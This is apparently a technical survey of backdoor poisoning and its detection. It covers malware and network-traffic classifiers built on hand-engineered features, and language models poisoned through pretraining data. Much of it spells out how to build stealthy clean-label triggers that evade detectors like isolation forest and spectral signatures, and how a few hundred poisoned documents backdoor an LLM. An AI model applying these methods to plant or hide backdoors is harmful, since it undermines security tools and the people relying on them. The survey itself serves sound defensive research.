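# Backdoor detection in hand-engineered security features and in language-model representations

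## Backdoors, feature spaces and what a detector examines

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. It appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its owner expects, so ordinary accuracy tests seldom reveal the backdoor. Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning the training data with altered examples, from which the model learns to link the trigger to the behaviour while also learning its intended task. An attacker with access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can also edit them directly.

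In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) trace the idea of a backdoor to BadNets, a 2017 computer vision demonstration in which a small visual mark made an image classifier misread a stop sign. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that called backdoors "trojans", built 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored, to find out which detectors could distinguish the backdoored models from the clean ones. Its later rounds included malware classifiers and language models, where triggers take very different forms.

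### A malware trigger and a text trigger

Some classifiers sort Windows programs into malicious and benign using hand-engineered features, which are measurements that people defined before training, such as file size or the number of web addresses in the file. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on such classifiers. One trigger fixes 17 features at once, including a size of 1,202,385 bytes, 279 web addresses, 41 writable sections and a timestamp in September 2011. The attacker edits harmless programs to have these values, then uploads them to the public feeds from which security companies collect training data. Antivirus engines correctly label the altered files benign, so this is called clean-label poisoning. Later, the attacker gives a piece of malware the same 17 values to try to make the classifier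 label it benign.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. For malware, the rate counts only files that a clean model would have caught, since the others evade detection without a backdoor. One attack limited to these 17 measurements poisoned 1% of the training set. The classifier still caught 56% of the triggered malware, so the success rate was 44%.

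In a language model, the trigger is text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included a small number of poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary prose, followed by the trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes). After training, the models wrote normally until the trigger phrase appeared, then produced gibberish. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create this backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Clean-label attacks have no exact counterpart here, because pretraining text has no labels and the attacker writes both the trigger and what follows it.

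Gibberish is easy to notice, so the same team also planted a trigger that switches the output from English to German. They measured attack success, how often the model stayed in English without the trigger, and how often it stayed in English when given a similar but incorrect trigger. The last measure matters for detection because a backdoor that doesn't respond to similar triggers is hard to find by accident. In *Gaperon* (2025), comparable language-switching triggers, each planted with 25,600 samples, had attack success rates of over 89% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and over 98% in models with 8 and 24 billion.

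A backdoored model can look the same as a clean one on ordinary prompts. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoned models that had gone through the later training stages produced the attacker's payload on 0.0% of ordinary prompts in a shell-command test. Their capability scores matched those of models trained without poison.

### Files, feature vectors and learned representations

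*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) provides terms for what a classifier or detector examines. The problem space contains the actual objects, such as programs, PDFs, network traffic and texts. A feature mapping φ turns each object *z* into a list of *n* numbers, *x* = φ(*z*), and the possible lists form the feature space. For the Windows programs above, *n* is 2,351. For network traffic, *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) uses counts of connections and the sums, minima and maxima of packets and bytes within a time window, such as 30 seconds.

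The definition also covers mappings that a model learns. When a neural network processes an input, each of its internal units produces a number, called an activation. The activations form a learned representation, whose meaning nobody assigned in advance. File measurements and a language model's activations therefore both form feature spaces, each with a different φ.

Poisoning can change a learned representation but not the values of hand-engineered features, and this matters for detection. Training on poisoned examples may alter how much file size affects the classifier's verdict, but a triggered file has the same 2,351 feature values before and after the attack. In a learned representation, the values themselves can change with training. Since a backdoored model behaves differently when the trigger is present, something in its activations must differ too. This gives a defender a reason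 to examine the activations, though the difference may not be large, simple or easy to locate.

Getting back from features to objects is awkward in both settings. Usually φ has no inverse, because a list of numbers does not determine a file and some lists correspond to no working file. Edits to a file also have side effects. Adding a writable section to a Windows program raises both the count of writable sections and the total count of sections, so an attacker cannot set the two independently. With text, the attacker avoids this problem by typing the trigger, but the defender must work backwards from a suspicious pattern of activations to the words that caused it.

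Classifiers for security data can use either hand-engineered or learned features. In the TrojAI programme, the PDF classifiers received 135 measurements per document, but the network-traffic classifiers received the first 784 bytes of each session, arranged as a 28 by 28 image, and had to learn their own features from it.

Most current language models are transformers, which are networks of stacked layers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which the layers read and add to. Backdoor researchers often use two tools to examine activations such as these vectors. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. One version subtracts the average activation for clean inputs from the average for triggered ones, then scores new inputs along the resulting direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations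 as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is called an SAE feature, and researchers hope that some features correspond to recognisable things, perhaps including a trigger.

### Four detection tasks

"Backdoor detection" can mean any of four jobs, and they call for different access.

| Task | What the detector judges | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding poisoned records | Each training example | The training data; for some methods, also a model trained on it |
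| Judging a model | One whole model | The weights, or the ability to query the model; often other models with known status |
| Flagging a triggered input | Each input while the model is in use | The input; for many methods, also the model's outputs or activations |
| Recovering the trigger | Candidate triggers | The model, usually with gradients, and some clean inputs on which to try candidates |

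(Gradients show how the output responds to small changes in the input.)

A security company that trains its own malware classifier has the training data and can search it for poisoned examples. A firm that downloads a finished model can't do this, which is why TrojAI focused on examining the models themselves for backdoors. Some of its detectors compute statistics on a model's weights, without running the model, and compare them with statistics from models known to be clean or backdoored.

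Some defenses look for suspicious inputs instead of examining the model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes ONION, a filter that deletes words that look out of place in a sentence before the model reads it. Across five attacks on older language models, ONION cut attack success by over 40% on average and lowered accuracy on clean text by about 1%. A defender can use it without learning whether the model has a backdoor.

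The least clear distinction is between recovering a trigger and judging whether a model is backdoored. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that existing model-level detectors for language tasks rely either on reconstructing possible triggers or on intermediate representations. Detectors of the first kind search for a pattern that pushes many clean inputs to the same wrong output, and declare the model backdoored if they find one. But finding such a pattern does not prove that anyone planted it. Reese and colleagues report that patches optimised against clean object-detection models can succeed more than half the time. Conversely, a detector can judge a model correctly without identifying the trigger. BAIT, a method from the TrojAI programme, looks for the attacker's intended output by trying each vocabulary item as a first word and checking whether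 the model continues with suspiciously high certainty. On 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, it separated backdoored from clean models almost perfectly without the trigger phrase.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose 10 of 1,000 training files are poisoned, and a detector flags 20 files, 8 of them poisoned. Precision is the share of flagged files that are poisoned, here 8 of 20, or 40%. Recall is the share of poisoned files that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. Here it is 53%.

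All three depend on the threshold the detector uses to separate suspicious cases from clean ones, but AUROC does not. It is the probability that the detector scores a random bad case above a random clean one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering. TrojAI adopted it as its main measure after problems with cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes severely. Teams had spent considerable effort adjusting and clipping their probabilities to avoid the penalty.

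A detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. If one input in 10,000 carries a trigger, a detector that catches every triggered input and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones has an AUROC of at least 0.99, yet raises about 100 false alarms for each real one. Similar AUROCs can also measure different things. An AUROC over whole models measures how well a detector identifies backdoored models, while an AUROC over inputs to a single model measures how well it identifies triggered inputs. F1 scores also depend on what is being classified. In their mitigation study, Severi and colleagues use F1 to score the repaired classifier on ordinary test data, not to score the search for poison.

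### Four things that can vary

A detector may do well because of the feature space it works in, its detection method, a trigger that happened to be conspicuous, or what its designers knew beforehand.

Triggers vary more than the two examples above suggest. In text, they include rare words, styles, sentence patterns and strings that an attacker optimises with gradients. *ConfGuard* (2025) also distinguishes triggers by who activates them. An attacker may insert a secret string, or may choose a common word so that ordinary users activate the backdoor unknowingly. A filter like ONION is suited to removing odd words, so it has little to delete when the trigger is a style.

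The strength of the backdoor also affects detection. Four TrojAI detectors had a perfect AUROC on strongly backdoored language models, but their results varied widely on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, and in the worst case were little better than guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, the same change caused a median drop in AUROC of less than 0.05.

Prior knowledge can include verified clean data, examples of triggered inputs, a hint about the type of trigger, or a reference model that is believed to be clean and can be compared with the suspect one. Such knowledge can help a lot. Severi and colleagues tested Selective Amnesia, which removes backdoors rather than detecting them, on a network-traffic classifier. Clean data equal to 1% of the training set was too little to stop the attack, but with 5%, attack success fell from about 0.65 to 0.30. Clean data is expensive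 in security because experts must check it by hand.

A comparison that changes several of these factors at once cannot show which one caused a difference in results. In TrojAI, for example, SRI International's trigger-recovery detectors reached an AUROC of 0.99 on Android malware classifiers, 0.71 on network-traffic classifiers and 1.00 on language models. The perfect score may reflect the test conditions more than anything about learned representations, so it doesn't establish that backdoors are easier to detect in language models than in traffic classifiers. The language-model round tested only 12 models, all fine-tuned from the same existing model, and Reese and colleagues say that a shared starting point makes detection much easier. The triggers were also fixed phrases, which the models had learned so thoroughly that, given the word "mercury", one would complete the trigger "mercury laboratory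 thermometer" on its own.

Even when the detection method stays the same, changing the feature space can also change how much information about the attack the defender uses. In the malware attack study, Severi and colleagues ran isolation forest, an algorithm that picks out rare and unusual points, on the same kind of poisoned data in two feature spaces. With all 2,351 measurements, it found about 1% of the poisoned files. With the 32 most important measurements, it found all 6,000 for two of the three trigger designs. But the defenders had chosen those 32 because they assumed, correctly, that the attacker would target important measurements. Against the third design, which copies combinations of values already common among benign programs, the algorithm found only 204 of the 6,000 files using the 32 measurements. To isolate the effect of the feature space, one would have to run the same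 detector on the same poisoned data with hand-engineered and then with learned features, and provide the same information about the attack both times.

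## How triggers are built from malware and network-flow features

An attacker builds a trigger from hand-engineered features by choosing which entries in the feature list to fix and what values to give them. The choice is limited to the listed features that the attacker can change by altering a file or adding traffic.

### What the lists contain

Anderson and Roth (2018) published *EMBER*, a dataset of measurements from 1.1 million Windows programs, so that researchers could compare malware classifiers on the same data. The dataset describes each program in readable form, listing its size, header fields, imported and exported functions, section names and sizes, byte-value counts, and statistics about the text inside, such as how many strings look like web addresses. These descriptions vary in length because some programs import many more functions than others, but a classifier needs a fixed-length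 input, so code released with the data converts each description into 2,351 numbers, largely by feature hashing.

Feature hashing assigns each name to one of a fixed number of bins by a rule that scatters names as if at random. In EMBER, imported functions share 1,024 bins, the libraries they come from share 256, and exported functions share 128. Section sizes, section entropies (a measure of how random the bytes look) and the sections' sizes in memory get 50 bins each. Together, these groups fill 1,558 of the 2,351 entries. Because many names can land in one bin, an analyst can't tell from a high value which function the program imports. Another 512 entries record how often each byte value occurs, overall or at different levels of entropy. These entries have an exact meaning, but an analyst can learn little from knowing that 2% of a program's bytes have the value 139.

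Drebin, a collection of 5,560 malicious and 123,453 benign Android apps, has a much longer feature list that is easier to read. Each of its more than 545,000 yes/no entries records whether an app contains a particular item. *Addressing malware family concept drift with triplet autoencoder* (2025) lists the groups of entries. Hardware components, requested permissions, app components and filtered intents (the kinds of request an app offers to handle) come from the manifest, the file that declares what an app is and what it needs. Restricted and suspicious system calls, permissions actually used and network addresses come from the app's code. The length of the list depends on which apps researchers collect. *DeepTrust* (2025) gives 1,461,078 entries of the same design for a different set of apps.

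Contagio is smaller, with 10,000 PDF files, half of them malicious, and 135 measurements of each.

Network-flow features often come from the logs of Zeek, a monitoring tool that writes one line per connection. Each line gives the addresses and ports at both ends, the protocol, the start time and duration, the packets and bytes sent each way, and one of 13 states describing how the connection opened and closed. In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) grouped these lines by 30-second window, internal address and destination port. For each group, they computed the kinds of statistics mentioned earlier for duration, packets and bytes, and counted connections by protocol and by state. They also counted how many different external addresses and ports each internal machine contacted in the window. The classifier receives only these summaries.

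### Choosing features and values

Most of EMBER's 2,351 entries have little influence on the verdict for any given file. To find the influential ones, Severi and colleagues, in their malware study, used SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method that divides a classifier's output for one input among the input's features:

score(*x*) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here the score is the log-odds that the file is malicious, φ₀ is a baseline, and φⱼ is the contribution of feature *j*. A positive contribution pushes the verdict towards malicious and a negative one towards benign. The same file size can contribute differently in two files because its effect depends on the other features.

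A feature's overall importance is the sum of its contributions across all files, taken either with their signs or as absolute values. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the score of half the files and subtracts 2 from the rest. Its signed total is zero because it favours neither class on average, but its absolute total is large because the classifier relies on it heavily. Severi and colleagues used absolute totals in one attack strategy and signed totals in another. In both, they allowed only values that already occur in benign training files.

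The Independent strategy takes the features with the largest absolute totals and chooses a value for each one separately. One version picks the rarest value. Another picks a more common value that hardly affects the verdict on files that have it. Either way, the clean data does little to counteract the poisoned files. If only three benign programs have a certain linker version, 6,000 poisoned programs with that version will determine what the classifier learns about it.

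The weakness of this strategy is that it combines values from different real files. After only three or four features, no original file had the full combination, so the poisoned files sat together in an otherwise empty region of the feature space, where an outlier detector could find them. When Severi and colleagues added independent triggers to benign files, even a neural network trained on clean data often recognised almost none of those files as benign.

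The Combined strategy builds a trigger one feature and value at a time. It starts with the feature whose signed total points most strongly to benign, and gives it a common value that also points to benign. It then discards every file without that value, recalculates the totals on the remaining files, and repeats. Each new value comes from a file that has all the earlier ones, so the finished combination must exist in real files. Even with 32 features, hundreds or thousands of original files matched the trigger. Adding a Combined trigger to benign files changed the clean neural network's accuracy on them by only about 0.3 percentage points on average. Isolation forest did poorly against this design because it looks for odd combinations, and these triggers use combinations already found in real files.

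### How well the malware triggers worked

Severi and colleagues attacked two EMBER classifiers. LightGBM sums the outputs of many small decision trees, and EmberNN is a four-layer neural network. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded when 6,000 files (1% of the training set) were poisoned.

| Classifier and trigger | Independent, rarest values | Independent, values with little effect | Combined |
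|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, any 4 features | 69 | 60 | 46 |
| LightGBM, any 8 features | 85 | 97 | 76 |
| LightGBM, any 16 features | over 99 | over 99 | over 99 |
| LightGBM, 17 editable features | 41 | 44 | 17 |
| EmberNN, any 16 features | 66 | 63 | 89 |
| EmberNN, any 32 features | 88 | 80 | 95 |
| EmberNN, any 128 features | 98 | 98 | 99 |

With eight freely chosen features, the best attack cut LightGBM's accuracy on triggered malware from 100% to below 3%, while its accuracy on ordinary files stayed at about 98.6%. The neural network needed larger triggers, and the Combined strategy was both the most effective and the least conspicuous against it. Adding poisoned files did not reliably improve attacks on the network. With one 16-feature Independent trigger, the success rate fell from 79% to 46% as their number rose from 3,000 to 12,000.

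The row for editable features is the most realistic one. An attacker can't easily work out which changes to a program would produce a wanted value in a hashed bin, so Severi and colleagues set aside all the hashed entries. That left 35 they could edit directly, and 17 after they removed entries whose values depend on one another. Success against LightGBM fell from over 99% to 44% at best, even though the trigger had one more feature, because the attacker had fewer features to choose from. Raising the poison to 2% of the training set restored most of the lost success.

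The restriction hurt the Combined strategy most. Its success rate was 17% against LightGBM and 15% against EmberNN, compared with 59% for the rarest-value trigger against EmberNN. So the trigger that was hardest to find in the training data was also the least effective in its realistic form.

Triggers can also fail when they are added to real programs. Severi and colleagues tried to add the LightGBM trigger to 100 malware files and ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment for observing suspicious programs. Before the change, 93 of the files behaved maliciously, but only 47 took the trigger and still did so. Most of the files that could not take the trigger were already larger than the file size it required.

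The attacker needs little knowledge of the victim's classifier. A 16-feature trigger designed with 20% of the training data did almost as well as one designed with all of it. Another trigger, chosen by studying EmberNN, still lowered LightGBM's accuracy on triggered malware by about 82 percentage points. This makes sense if the useful features and values reflect regularities in the data that any good classifier would learn. The attack is weaker, however, when the attacker faces several limits at once. With a 17-feature trigger designed using the Combined strategy, a fifth of the data and a different model from the victim's, the attack lowered accuracy by only about 11 points at 1% poisoning and 40 points at 4%.

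The Combined strategy also worked on other file types, with triggers of 30 features. On Contagio's PDFs, poisoning 1.5% of the training data gave an average success rate of 79%, though results at lower poisoning rates varied a lot. On Drebin's Android apps, where Severi and colleagues allowed only additions to the hardware and permission entries, poisoning 2% of the training data gave an average success rate of 57%.

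### Which benign files carry the trigger

These experiments did not show how much the values matter once the features are fixed. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) held the features constant and varied how the values were chosen. They also compared two ways of choosing the benign files to poison: at random, or by similarity to malware. They used the later, 2018 version of EMBER and the 64-bit Windows programs in its successor, *EMBER2024*. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) assembled EMBER2024 from 3.2 million files first seen between September 2023 and December 2024. The table gives average success rates against LightGBM, in per cent, at 1% poisoning.

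| How the attacker chose values | EMBER 2018, random files | EMBER 2018, malware-like files | EMBER2024, random files | EMBER2024, malware-like files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest | 78 | 98 | 16 | 99 |
| Little effect on the verdict | 70 | 99 | 15 | 99 |
| Occur together in benign files | 47 | 87 | 7 | 72 |
| Copied from typical benign files | 6 | 43 | 3 | 67 |

With random files from EMBER 2018, triggers built from the same features had success rates from 6% to 78%, depending on the values assigned to those features. On the newer data, none of these triggers had much effect unless the attacker also chose benign files that resembled malware. This is probably because an ordinary benign program already has many features that the classifier can use to label it benign, so the trigger adds little. A program that resembles malware has few such features, so the classifier must learn to rely on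 the trigger.

Each of these numbers is an average of only three runs, and for the triggers copied from typical files, results on malware-like files had a standard deviation of 18 to 20 percentage points. Utomo and colleagues also changed only feature vectors, without building working programs. In *RAMP*, which attacks detectors that read a program's raw bytes, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that triggers designed in feature space may lose strength in real files.

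*Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) describes a clean-label backdoor that helps only the attacker's own malware family evade detection. Malware authors have little reason to protect other people's malware, and the narrower backdoor is harder to notice.

### Triggers made of connections

In network traffic, the attacker can't write a value into the feature list at all, since each value summarises many connections. Severi, Boboila and colleagues therefore designed their trigger in feature space and then looked for real traffic that would produce it. Their attack has five phases:

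1. Select the features that matter most to the classifier.
2. Choose ideal values for them.
3. Find the malicious data point whose values come closest to the ideal.
4. Identify the run of consecutive connections behind those values. This run is the trigger.
5. Add those connections to benign traffic that will enter the training set.

An attacker can add connections to a time window but can't remove existing ones, so the ideal values lie near the top of the range for malicious traffic, where extra connections can reach them.

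The researchers selected eight features and compared SHAP with two simpler measures of feature importance, entropy and Gini, which come from a decision tree trained on the attacker's own small dataset. On traffic from the Neris botnet, a network of hijacked computers, entropy worked best on average. The attack's success rate against a tree-based classifier reached 0.7 with only 0.1% of the training points poisoned, and entropy gave 0.95 at 1%. The entropy version is easier to carry out than the SHAP version because it requires no queries to the victim's classifier. The attack barely reduced accuracy on clean traffic, with the F1 score falling by less than 0.037 on average.

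These averages combine runs that tended to do either well or badly, partly because triggers with more connections worked better. Eight randomly selected features sometimes worked too, when they happened to include useful ones. When the classifier used features learned by an autoencoder instead of these statistics, the attack needed much more poisoned data.

A run of connections copied from a botnet may look out of place in benign traffic. To disguise it, Severi, Boboila and colleagues generated some triggers with a Bayesian network, a model of how variables depend on one another. It writes the probability of a whole set of values as a product:

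p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × p(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Each variable is a field in the connection log, and its parents are the fields it directly depends on. For example, if the selected features require a TCP connection to port 80, the model keeps those values, which carry the backdoor, and fills in the other fields to resemble the attacker's sample of ordinary traffic. It draws a service that is common on port 80, a connection state that is common for that service, and byte counts that suit the number of packets.

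The generated triggers were smaller than the copied ones and worked about as well. Against the tree-based classifier, full copies, shortened copies and generated triggers all had success rates above 0.8 once at least 0.5% of the training data was poisoned. Against a neural network, the full copy reached about 0.7 and the generated trigger slightly more, but a shortened copy reached only 0.4.

The evidence that generated triggers blend in is less convincing. Severi and colleagues report that, at 1% poisoning, the poisoned training set differed less from the clean training set than ordinary training traffic differed from ordinary test traffic. But 99% of the data points were the same in both training sets, so the overall difference was bound to be small. Severi and colleagues also acknowledge that the model could generate TCP connections that are impossible in practice.

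### Can a person read the trigger?

Most of EMBER's hand-engineered entries are hard to read, because people defined only the hashing rule and the resulting bins have no useful names. The hashing also stops an attacker from setting those entries in a working program, so a trigger there has to use the 17 editable features, which all have plain names. Some of the trigger values are implausible. One trigger sets the major operating system version to 38,078, whereas the example program in Anderson and Roth has version 6. An analyst who saw that number would probably be suspicious, but would first need a reason to look at that file among 600,000. Clear names don't help much against a Combined trigger either, because its values appear together in genuine programs.

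EMBER2024 makes more of the feature list readable, though some entries are still hashed. Its 2,568 entries include counts for 76 kinds of suspicious or informative text, 88 warnings and errors from parsing damaged or unusual files, and facts about the program's digital signature. The attacker gains little from the additions, since Utomo and colleagues judged only 19 entries in the new list safe to use in a trigger, compared with 17 in the 2018 version.

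Flow statistics, by contrast, have clear names, but an attacker can't change one without changing others. A few extra connections raise the connection count and the total bytes, and may also alter the longest duration or the number of external addresses. In *PCAP-Backdoor*, Chathoth and Lee (2025) added packets to benign traffic without targeting particular values in the classifier's 115 statistics. With 2% of the training data poisoned, the attack's success rate ranged from 0.39 for traffic from the Mirai botnet to 0.98 for a flooding attack on industrial equipment. In a separate test, the trigger worked whether the classifier used all 115 statistics or only those on timing, packet size or sockets, so an analyst would find many shifted values rather than a single one that identifies the trigger.

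Traffic triggers can also be very easy to read. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) built a trigger from one of 121 flow features, the highest "time to live" among a flow's packets. Time to live is a counter that limits how many network hops a packet can make. Its highest value per flow normally ranged from 62 to 64 in their data, and the trigger set it to 66. With the trigger in 1% of the data, the classifier's accuracy on malicious flows fell from 91% to 5% whenever the value was 66. Also setting the lowest time to live to 61 brought accuracy down to 0%. Høyheim and colleagues relabelled the triggered malicious flows as benign, which a clean-label attack does not do. The relabelling probably explains why one or two odd values were enough, when the clean-label attack on Zeek statistics used eight features.

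## Detecting poisoned records in hand-engineered features

A defender who holds the training data can search it for poisoned records without knowing the trigger. In a clean-label attack every poisoned record has a benign label, so the defender can ignore the malicious half of a dataset like EMBER. In the malware experiments by Severi and colleagues, the benign half contained about 300,000 files, 6,000 of them poisoned. A defender who picked benign files at random would find a poisoned one about 2% of the time.

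They tested isolation forest and two other detectors, spectral signatures and HDBSCAN. Each relies on a different guess about how poisoned records stand out.

### How the detectors work

Isolation forest assumes that poisoned records are easy to separate from the others. It builds many random trees, each in three steps:

1. Draw a small random sample of records, commonly 256.
2. Pick a random feature and a random cut-off between its lowest and highest values in the sample, and split the sample there.
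3. Split each part again in the same way until every record is alone or the tree reaches its depth limit, commonly eight splits.

An unusual record tends to end up alone after only a few splits. The algorithm averages this path length, h(x), over all the trees and turns it into a score:

s(x) = 2^(−h(x) / c(n))

Here c(n) is the typical path length for a sample of n records, about 10.2 when n is 256. It exceeds eight because the algorithm adds an estimate of the remaining path for records that a tree has not fully separated. A record with a typical path length scores 0.5, and one isolated after an average of four splits scores 0.76. The defender discards the records with the highest scores.

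The small samples help against poisoning. In the full dataset, 6,000 files with the same trigger values would be hard to isolate, since no split on a trigger feature can separate them from one another. A sample of 256 benign files contains only about five of them, and a single split may separate all five from the rest of the sample.

Spectral signatures start from the direction in which the data varies most. The defender subtracts the average record μ from every record, then uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find that direction, v. Each record's score depends on how far it lies from the average along v:

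score(x) = ((x − μ) · v)²

Researchers designed the method for the hidden layers of neural networks. Severi and colleagues adapted it to file measurements and removed the 15% of benign files with the highest scores. The method should work if the poisoned records differ from the rest so consistently that they determine v, the direction in which the data vary most. But benign programs also differ greatly from one another, and those differences may determine v instead.

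HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, looks for dense groups, which poisoned records might form because they share trigger values. It first computes each record's core distance, the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, which is small in crowded regions. It then replaces the ordinary distance d between two records with the mutual reachability distance, which *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (2019) defines as:

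max{core(a), core(b), d(a, b)}

If two records are 1 unit apart but one has a core distance of 4, the algorithm treats them as 4 units apart. This pushes isolated records away from everything else and leaves distances within dense groups almost unchanged. The algorithm then links all the records into a tree with the shortest possible total length and cuts the links, starting with the longest. A group that splits off counts as a new cluster only if it has a minimum number of records.

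Severi and colleagues set that minimum at 3,000, so a smaller number of planted files could not form a separate cluster. They then gave each record a silhouette score, which compares its distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster. They deleted records with a probability that depended on this score.

### Results on poisoned malware data

The table shows results for LightGBM with triggers made from the 17 editable features. The detectors used only the 32 most important features. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on triggered malware before the defence and after retraining on the remaining files.

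| Detector | Trigger | Poisoned files removed | Benign files removed | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Independent, rarest values | 6,000 | 11,184 | 59%, 99% |
| Isolation forest | Independent, values with little effect | 6,000 | 11,480 | 56%, 99% |
| Isolation forest | Combined | 204 | 8,927 | 83%, 84% |
| Spectral signatures | Independent, rarest values | 962 | 45,000 | 59%, 71% |
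| Spectral signatures | Independent, values with little effect | 961 | 44,999 | 56%, 67% |
| Spectral signatures | Combined | 328 | 45,000 | 83%, 79% |
| HDBSCAN | Independent, rarest values | 3,825 | 102,251 | 59%, 74% |
| HDBSCAN | Independent, values with little effect | 3,372 | 93,430 | 56%, 71% |
| HDBSCAN | Combined | 1,607 | 115,282 | 83%, 84% |

The count of benign files removed by spectral signatures was almost exactly 45,000 no matter how many poisoned files the method found, which suggests that the benign counts include the poisoned files. If they do, about half of the files that isolation forest removed for the Independent triggers were poisoned; if not, about a third were.

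When only the feature space changed, from 32 selected features to all 2,351, isolation forest went from finding every file with an Independent trigger to finding about 1% of poisoned files. The trees choose features at random, which can explain much of this drop. If 17 of the 2,351 features carry the trigger, a path of eight random splits has only about a 6% chance of using any of them. If all 17 are among the 32 selected features, more than half of all splits use one.

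Readable feature names did not help the algorithm, because it does not use them. With the full feature lists, it found none of the poisoned apps in Drebin and 12.5% of the poisoned PDFs in Contagio. Triggers appear in 30 of 135 features in Contagio, 17 of 2,351 in EMBER and 30 of more than 545,000 in Drebin. This share fits the results better than readability does, but three datasets with different triggers are weak evidence for a rule.

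**Changing only the detection method.** Isolation forest found all 6,000 poisoned files when the attack used the Independent trigger whose values have little effect, while HDBSCAN found 3,372 and spectral signatures found 961. The gap is wider when the benign files lost are also counted. Spectral signatures did barely better than removing 15% of the files at random, which would catch about 900 poisoned ones. HDBSCAN discarded 31% of the benign files to catch 56% of the poisoned ones. When Severi and colleagues repeated this test with the neural network EmberNN and its own trigger, HDBSCAN did no better than chance, removing 42% of both the poisoned and the benign files.

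Changing only the trigger, to the Combined trigger, reduced isolation forest's performance to close to chance. It removed 204 poisoned and 8,927 benign files, a precision of about 2.2%, when picking at random would give 2%. On EmberNN's Combined trigger, its precision was 1.3%, below chance. HDBSCAN and spectral signatures also did worse than chance on LightGBM's Combined trigger, removing a smaller share of the poisoned files than of the benign ones.

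Accuracy after retraining is a less reliable measure of how well a method detects poisoned files. In one EmberNN test, HDBSCAN removed 3,075 poisoned files, yet accuracy on triggered malware fell from 41% to 35% after retraining, perhaps because HDBSCAN had also removed nearly half of the benign examples. In another, spectral signatures found only 904 of the files with the Combined trigger, about as many as random selection would find, but accuracy rose from 85% to 97%.

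### Hiding the trigger without weakening it

When limited to editable features, the Combined trigger was hard to find but weak. Utomo and colleagues later showed that attackers can largely avoid this trade-off. They tested the older strategies and several new ways to choose values for the same trigger features. One new strategy combines two earlier ideas by choosing values that have little effect on the verdict and occur together in real benign files. Another sets each feature to its 95th-percentile value.

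When the attacker poisoned benign files that resembled malware, the trigger with co-occurring values succeeded 99% of the time on EMBER2024, and isolation forest found only 10% of the poisoned files. The percentile trigger succeeded 93% of the time, and isolation forest found 29% of the poisoned files. On EMBER 2018, the trigger with co-occurring values succeeded 79% of the time with 1% of the poisoned files found, and the percentile trigger succeeded 94% of the time with 6% found. When the trigger used the rarest values, isolation forest again found all the poisoned files on both datasets.

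HDBSCAN and spectral signatures showed the same general pattern. On malware-like files, spectral signatures found 59% to 98% of the poison for the two older Independent designs but less than 10% for the two new ones. The higher figures are far above the near-chance results in the earlier study. One possible reason is that Utomo and colleagues standardised the features, putting them on a common scale. Without this step, a feature with very large numbers, such as file size in bytes, can dominate the direction of greatest variation. They also set isolation forest and spectral signatures to flag 2% of records when 1% of the training data was poisoned, whereas a real defender would have to guess how much poison to expect.

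### Isolation forest on network flows

Isolation forest did badly on botnet traffic, even when trained on clean data. In their network-flow study, Severi and colleagues trained it on a clean 10% of the training set, then used it to find poison at a rate of 1%. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall. Random guessing would score about 0.01, the share of poisoned records. Isolation forest scored 0.045 to 0.099, which is better than chance but far too low to be useful. Its F1 scores were 0.012 to 0.019, no better than flagging every record.

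Severi and colleagues report no step that narrowed the flow statistics to the most important ones, so this test resembles the one with all 2,351 EMBER features more than the one with 32. The test also casts doubt on the value of disguising the trigger. With triggers based on entropy, isolation forest found the connections generated to resemble ordinary traffic slightly more easily than those copied from the botnet, with an area of 0.078 compared with 0.056.

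### Clustering followed by repeated retraining

Both studies left the defender without a dependable method against the less conspicuous triggers. In their 2024 mitigation study, Severi and colleagues added a second source of evidence, the way a classifier responds to each group of records. Their defence has four stages:

1. Fit a decision tree to part of the data and keep only the most important features, 4 of 1,152 for network flows and 16 of 2,351 for malware.
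2. Group the benign records with OPTICS, a clustering algorithm that can find groups of different densities.
3. Train a classifier on the largest cluster plus all the malicious records. Measure its average loss, the penalty for wrong or unsure predictions, on every other cluster. Add the 5% of clusters with the lowest loss to the training set, retrain, and repeat.
4. Stop when 80% of the clusters are in the training set, and treat the rest as suspicious.

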